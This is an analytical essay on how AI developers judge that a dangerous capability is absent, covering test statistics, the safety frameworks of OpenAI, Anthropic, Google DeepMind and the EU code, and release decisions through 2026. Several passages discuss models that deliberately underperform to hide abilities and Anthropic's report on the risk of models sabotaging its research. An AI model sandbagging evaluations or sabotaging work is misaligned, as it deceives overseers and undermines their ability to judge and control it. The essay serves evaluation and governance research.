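In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the question as a one-sided statistical test. A developer chooses a threshold $p_0$, assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high, and rejects this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be very unlikely at a success rate of $p_0$. The burden of proof is therefore on the claim that the capability is absent. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs 299 attempts with no successes, or 473 with at most one, to conclude that the success rate is below the threshold.

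Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For instance, even zero successes in 100 attempts could not justify concluding that a model's success rate is below 1%, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have a 37% chance of never succeeding.

Small tests are also bad for developers whose models are acceptable. A model with a true rate of 0.5% is well under the 1% threshold but has only a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts. A larger test that allows a few successes would pass it more often.

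Their sequential version reduces the number of attempts by checking the evidence after each one. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. Each failure lowers the odds of the higher rate by just under 1%, and each success multiplies them by ten. If the model never succeeds, the developer can stop after 326 attempts, while two early successes are enough to conclude that the rate is 1%. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 628. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 400 attempts on average, over a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the reduction at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

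Testing for several dangers at once raises the required number of clean attempts again. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and the developer tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each capability then needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299. The paper also covers the Simes correction, which is less strict.

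All these limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, also at ICML in 2026, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find that the number of tests needed to support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks depends on how much the settings differ. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real requests came from ordinary users, though, and the benchmarks might be closer to what attackers send.

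### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A longer test also can't show what the model would have done with better prompts, better tools or more training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make this central to their case against relying on evaluations. They argue that a model that breaks into a computer system has conclusively shown it can do at least that much, so evaluations set a lower bound on its capabilities. If it doesn't break in, the testers may have failed to bring out the ability. Evaluations can't set an upper bound because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do.

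A good example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, at first exploited 5% of them. Google researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer with a threshold of 50%, or even 10%, would have passed the model on the first result and failed it on the second.

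Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, where testers only need to bring out more of the model's ability than an attacker could. Testers may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. But they lose these advantages if an attacker steals the model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that testers in 2024 were good enough to outdo well-funded governments.

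Their argument is logically right. One success proves that a model can do something, while any number of unsuccessful attempts is compatible with a hidden ability. But they also say that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". The easy test is a counterexample if its error rates are right. A pass on it doesn't prove that the model is harmless, but it divides the odds of danger by twelve. A failure proves that the model has at least the prerequisite skill, but the developer wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and the probability of that is still only 37%.

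We can also reasonably expect an easy test to have a higher sensitivity than a hard one, even with imperfect testers. Say that a dangerous model's true ability is 80 on some scale and that the testers bring out only 60. The model passes a hard test because it scores below the threshold of 75, but it fails an easy one because it scores above the threshold of 30. It would pass the easy test only if the testers missed more than half of its ability. GPT-4 Turbo shows that this can happen, so the 95% needs evidence from positive controls and can't rest on the task looking simple.

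Barnett and Thiergart have a separate objection to using such tests to make predictions. A model without the prerequisite skills may be closer to the dangerous ones than developers hope, or one improvement may produce both kinds of skill at once, so a somewhat more capable successor may not be safe to train. A pass is still equally good evidence about the model that took the test, but the successor needs its own test, which it may be too capable to pass.

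The easy test offers much less protection against a model that deliberately hides what it can do, which can give wrong answers to simple questions as well as hard ones. If every dangerous model did so, all of them would pass the easy test, along with the 60% of harmless models that really lack the skill. A pass would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 29%.

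## What do AI developers' rules say should follow from an evaluation result?

Most AI developers' rules allow the public release of a model that fails a capability evaluation, but the developer must first add safeguards that its own executives judge to be good enough. If the model passes, the developer doesn't have to add them. Scoring far below the threshold brings little or no further benefit, although Anthropic's rules have at times required a margin below it.

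The developers write these rules themselves and can change them. The rules also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: making biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, which OpenAI defines in words rather than scores. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools they had in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected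 to the right equipment.

OpenAI's framework requires no special safeguards for a model below High. If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must tighten security against theft and, before release, put safeguards against misuse in place. A model that reaches High in AI research needs only the tighter security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

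So a High rating delays a release at most, while a Critical rating stops the work until OpenAI has an adequate standard, which it writes itself. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity and paused work on it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then began rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed the Critical rating and tied the model's release to stronger safeguards.

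At OpenAI, a committee of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the group can recommend, such as approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Below High, this gate is a one-sided filter, so a model far below the threshold is treated the same as one just under it. Above High, the gate is compensatory, meaning that something else can make up for the result. A physics department with a similar rule would admit the applicant with a 690 on condition that they took a remedial course.

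OpenAI makes one exception, for models that deliberately underperform in tests. Its testers should either find a way to bring out the hidden ability or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Suppose the threshold is 50% of a set of hacking tasks and the testers think a model could be hiding up to 25 percentage points. A model that solves 10% then passes, because its upper estimate is 35%, but one that solves 40% fails, because its upper estimate is 65%. Scoring well below the threshold does help in this case, because it leaves room for error.

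### "Sufficiently far" from danger

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, left room for error. According to GovAI, the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic's policy also called for a sixfold buffer to give the company time to notice a problem before a model became dangerous. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units. The tests would then have to trigger the alarm for any model above 10. A model at 10 units would pass, but if the next tests came after at most a fourfold increase, its successor would trigger the alarm by 40 units.

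The buffer proved hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) admits, in a review of the policy's first year on its policy updates page, that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. Some of the tests also left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the figure of six and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

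Under this later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could also release a model that had crossed a threshold, provided that the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that nothing further was needed.

This looks like credit for a wide margin, but it is credit only up to a point. Write $k$ for the model's capability, $k^*$ for the threshold and $m$ for the distance that Anthropic considers sufficient:

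- If $k \le k^* - m$, release with ordinary safeguards
- If $k > k^* - m$, release only with stronger safeguards

The requirement moves the cut-off down by $m$. A model at twice the required distance got the same permission as one that barely had it, so the rule was still a one-sided filter, with a stricter line. (The wording left a gap for models that were neither far enough away nor clearly across. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4, which fell into that gap, as if it had crossed.)

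A stricter line is reasonable, since testers can miss a dangerous ability. But after Anthropic dropped the number, outsiders could no longer check whether a model was far enough away.

### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed trigger

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore treated the question as open and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

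Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split that commitment into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

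Anthropic's main reason was competition. The total risk depends on every developer, and if only the careful ones stop, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Those that stop also lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. A second reason was that lists of required safeguards written years ahead had proved too rigid. Anthropic preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety, without prescribing how.

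The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, answered this kind of criticism on the day the new policy was released. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a reader commenting on the post recalled that many Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it.

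Karnofsky is right about the wording, but the reader's complaint is still fair. People who believed the promise may have acted on it, for example by taking a job at Anthropic or by not pressing for regulation. Anthropic also withdrew the promise because it feared that careless developers would overtake a careful one that paused, a situation it conceded in version 3.0 had "not yet arisen".

The reasons for the change also support different parts of it. If tests can't show which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer has reason to replace the threshold with a fuller assessment, but not to stop promising a pause when that assessment comes out badly. Competition is a reason to drop the promise, but a developer could do that and still keep precise thresholds, so that everyone could see when it had crossed one.

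### What a result does under version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems with the access and ability to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take itself. For known weapons, it will keep its existing protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests. For new ones, it will extend those protections to more uses. None of the four lists includes holding back a release.

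Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is the case Anthropic wrote the new policy for and arguably the most dangerous one.

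Under version 3.4, Anthropic can still choose to pause on its own judgement, without any particular test result. It clarified in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic now bases its decisions on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. A risk report is close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely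 to be good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's protections would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misbehaviour.

A capability evaluation bears mostly on the claim about covert abilities. If later models got better at acting covertly, Anthropic could still argue that they were safe because they had no tendency to misbehave or because its monitoring would catch them. This reasoning is compensatory, but it has no fixed weights. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the argument is good enough. The report needs approval from the board and a separate trust only if it relies heavily on the point that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

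Here, unlike under the old policy, scoring well below a cut-off can reduce the other evidence a developer needs, though nobody has written down by how much. Anthropic writes that while the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, the argument for safety can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As that argument gets harder to maintain, a developer also needs evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's tendencies.

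### A threshold of two and a measurement of 1.97

Crossing a threshold may now have few consequences, as Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows. A model could meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

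Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other factors offset this and overall progress stays steady. Testing a single model can't show whether the threshold has been met, because that depends on the trend across several generations of models and on how fast they would have improved without AI's help.

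In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unpublished version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. No one could measure the growth precisely enough to tell the two apart, just as a physics exam can't distinguish a 690 from a 700.

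METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. These conclusions are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, not as the point where danger begins. The public can therefore learn little from a failure on this measure about whether Anthropic should release anything.

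On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current ones. The result commits it to the plans it had listed for this point, such as recording all critical AI development work and having AI search the records for signs of trouble. It also requires outside review of any risk report on such models if its public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Zinner notes that Anthropic has published too little of its forecasting for readers to judge the decision themselves.

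### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Its testers set lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give them warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, Google can release it only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case. Like Anthropic's old buffer, the alert thresholds make the cut-off stricter but give no extra credit for staying far below it.

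The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule that can block a release. Developers that choose to sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. The developer still sets the levels and makes the judgement, and it can respond to an unacceptable result by adding safeguards and assessing the model again. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for companies that want their own rules based mainly on the code.

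| Rules | What a pass permits | What a failure triggers | Value of a wide margin | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Release on a simpler argument for safety | Planned protections; delay only in two situations | Less to prove, by no fixed amount | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release without special safeguards | High: safeguards first. Critical: halt until OpenAI specifies adequate ones | None, unless the model may be hiding ability | Leadership, advised by a safety group |
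| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Release without a safety case for that danger | Safety case before release | None beyond the early alarm | Internal governance body |
| EU code, 2025 | Release if all serious risks are acceptable | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable | Some margin required | The developer |

### How much evidence would be enough?

AI developers describe the abilities that worry them, sometimes in detail, but say much less about what evidence would show that a model lacks them or that its safeguards work. India's civil service commission tells candidates that they need 66 marks out of 200, whereas OpenAI's standard for a High model is that its safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard super vague and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice,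 for safeguards against both misuse and misaligned models.

Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" but says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide, for all the leading developers at once, which arguments are adequate.

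Developers have good reason not to name their tests years ahead. Anthropic stopped doing so in 2024, explaining that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

But a developer can commit to a standard of proof without committing to a particular test. For instance, it could promise not to treat any ability as absent unless the upper limit on the model's success rate is below 1%, and to rely only on tests that had detected a stated share of models known to be dangerous. Both promises would still apply if the tasks changed, and an outsider could check whether the developer had kept them. A developer that made them would often find that it lacked the resources to run enough attempts, or had too few dangerous models to try the test on, and it would have to say so before the release.

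## What have evaluation results decided for recent AI models?

Developers have mostly responded to bad or unclear evaluation results by adding safeguards, and have seldom kept a model from the public. The two clearest cases of a developer holding a model back, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra, both involved concerns about hacking. In the biology cases discussed below, developers released every model in some form, including several that they could not confidently place below a threshold.

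### A danger Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The catalogue entry *System card* lists about ten kinds of evaluation, from questions about bioweapons to trials in which people planned how to acquire one. In one such trial, graders gave plans written with Opus 4 an average score of 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% for people with only the internet.

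According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Its policy then required a margin below the threshold, so uncertainty counted as a failure. Anthropic could still release the model because it had been preparing the protections since its previous model. They included filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security measures against theft. One of these measures limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so copying the model would take a thief a long time.

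Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead it kept extending them to new models, including Claude Opus 5 in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these protections, the biology filters, did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the release of Opus 4.

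OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run software. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High in biology and released it with the safeguards that rating requires. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the early alert for hacking but, in Google's judgement, did not reach the critical level. Google released the model, planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on protections.

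### 153 novices in a laboratory

Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like those for Opus 4 measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop bioweapons. An amateur who can't keep cells alive may get little use from a good written plan.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off.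 Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials to use.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

This interval excludes a tripling of the success rate but includes both a doubling and a fall by two thirds. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial doesn't refute them. It does refute the predicted success rates with AI, because four successes in 77 are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about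 13%. Mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but they may have doubled novices' small chance of success.

The result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate, with the underlying rate set to its best-fitting value in each case. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 28%.

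Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

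None of these limits applies to newer models or more practised users. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than real-world work in one respect, because participants did the tasks separately in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

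The trial doesn't show that the stronger protections for Opus 4 were unnecessary. A 2.5-fold benefit, the size of the effect in Anthropic's planning trial, is just inside the interval, so a developer that had to rule out such a benefit could not have done so with these data. The two trials measured different things, though.

### Passing with saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it can no longer separate them or show how much more they could do. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated many of the tests relevant to Anthropic's next thresholds, for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic therefore had to rely on other evidence and its own judgement when it concluded that the model was below those thresholds.

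For AI research, the evidence now comes mostly from the experience of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent models had beaten the best human results on many automated research tests, so the company did not run those tests on this model. The most important factor in its decision was that the model did not seem close to replacing the researchers who had been using it.

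In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel biological weapons, which is above the one for known weapons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives the main scores. Experts rated the model's help at 2 out of 4, plans written with it in a virology trial contained 4.3 critical failures, and it scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks. According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same summary, Anthropic's reasons included the model's poor sense of how complex an experiment should be.

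Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public because, as the essay *Claude Mythos* explains, the model could have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The part of Anthropic's report that applies its scaling policy covers autonomy and chemical and biological risks. The decision with the largest consequences therefore concerned a danger for which the policy had no threshold.

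In June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while only approved users can use Claude Mythos 5, which has looser ones. Anthropic again judged the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

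That admission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April definition of CB-2. Under that definition, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By September, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic lists an update to this threshold in its August risk report.

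The new wording requires more than significant help, which makes the threshold harder to meet, but the weapons need only be potentially catastrophic, not worse than COVID-19, which makes it easier. Anthropic had been comparing models with world-leading experts since at least April, so the new wording may only describe its existing practice. Even so, the April and September passes had different stated standards.

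Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that a US export-control directive cut off access to both versions on 12 June, though access to Fable later returned. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the episode showed how little infrastructure exists for making such decisions deliberately and explaining them. A dangerous advance in biology could provoke the same improvised response, and biological risks are harder to measure than hacking risks.

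### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published unusually detailed biology results for Mythos 5.1 in September. The second column below gives the level at which Anthropic considers a result notable. Reaching that level does not mean the model has crossed a threshold.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
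| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | All five criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | None stated | Median of 2 in biology |

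The first three tests concern known weapons, and the next two concern novel ones. Among the automated tests, only the screening test gave a clearly reassuring result, and Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. On the RNA task, one of the model's eight attempts predicted the sequences' behaviour better than the best human participant.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, as it had earlier models, although it found this hard to say with full confidence. For novel weapons, Anthropic relied on what people noticed while working with the model. They found that the model rarely had new ideas, accepted any framing the user gave it, sometimes misreported studies' conclusions, and drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. It also made scaling errors and gave dose figures that turned out to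 be guesses. None of the experts rated its help at 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

This is a reasonable way to assess a substitute for an expert. Prediction tests can't show whether a model would notice that a project is heading for failure, but someone who has worked with the model for days can tell. If experts are scarce because good judgement is scarce, a model that is good at modelling RNA but lacks judgement doesn't replace them.

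But one of Anthropic's exercises suggests the opposite. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. This looks like the substitution CB-2 describes, though the specialists were not world leaders, the task was defensive, and no team worked without the model.

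Anthropic's list of weaknesses is also more reassuring about some attackers than others. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught its errors, while other users carried them into their later work. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which may include someone who can catch a wrong dose even if they lack a world-leading specialist.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the decision depended too heavily on the opinions of a few people. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared the model's help to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0. Replacing one member of such a small and divided panel could change the overall assessment.

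The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic's test had not shown the model's full ability on the RNA task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the humans' time was worth two to ten times the model's budget. Cost is a debatable basis for comparison, but Anthropic's own results give the suspicion some support. In a second version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic could test whether the extra budget alone helps by providing it without the reports.

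Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the biology evidence, although it had brought in outside testers for other risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another outside review, also accepted that the model was not a world-leading expert. But neither group of reviewers could check the transcripts or the experts' full comments.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

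Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged it to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

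Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked how high a number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic had not said, so an outsider can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is a narrow pass or a comfortable one. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Mowshowitz rejected the judgement that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met.

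### Do gaps in measurement favour "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about the Mythos 5 decision, argues that thresholds like CB-2 bias developers towards finding that a model has not crossed them. No developer can ethically test whether a model could carry a novel weapon from design to use, so each test covers only part of the process. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. The essay stresses that this bias can happen without bad faith.

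Suppose that a weapon requires five abilities, that a model has all five, and that testers have an independent 90% chance of recognising each one. They will recognise all five only 59% of the time, so the model will pass 41% of the time even though each test is fairly good. Requiring proof of every ability makes the whole assessment a hard test in the earlier sense, with few false alarms and many missed dangers.

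Anthropic could fairly reply that a team has no weapon if it can't do one necessary step, so a single real gap is a sound reason to say that the model falls short. The strength of the essay's argument therefore depends on whether the gap is real and whether it matters. A lack of new ideas, for example, might not matter to a team that has its own.

The direction of the bias also depends on who has the burden of proof. For known weapons, Anthropic treats a model as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise, so doubt leads to more protection. For novel weapons, it has let doubtful cases pass. Under the 2025 rule for Opus 4, a judgement as unclear as the one on Mythos 5 would probably not have been enough to show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

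Anthropic restricted biological research more widely on Mythos 5 and its successors than on weaker models, even though it had not found that any of them had crossed CB-2. The essay acknowledges this but objects that such steps are left to the developer's discretion. It proposes warning levels below the main threshold, tied to measurable quantities such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much correction the model needs. For example, a developer could promise extra safeguards once a model saves an expert team ten working days. By the graders' estimates, Mythos 5.2 would have reached that warning level and Opus 5.5 would not.

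Such levels would cause more false alarms, because many harmless models save people time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that research on toxins can save lives, since scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. It still argues for keeping some blocks, because capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like such research.

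### What stopped a release

| Model | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Above the early alert for hacking, below the critical level | Release, with more frequent testing |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with known weapons not ruled out | Release with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology without definitive evidence | Release with the safeguards for High |
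| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Below the next thresholds, many tests saturated | Release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Below CB-2, but exceptionally good at hacking | No general release |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, June to November 2026 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Public version with wide biology filters, looser version for approved users |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Pause in development, release tied to stronger safeguards |

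Astra is the only case here in which a model crossed a threshold in the developer's written rules and work stopped, and it stopped only until OpenAI had better safeguards. When Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a danger in biology, they added safeguards but still released the model.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released Mythos 5.1 two weeks later under the higher rating. METR had earlier concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. In its August report, Anthropic also rated that risk "low".

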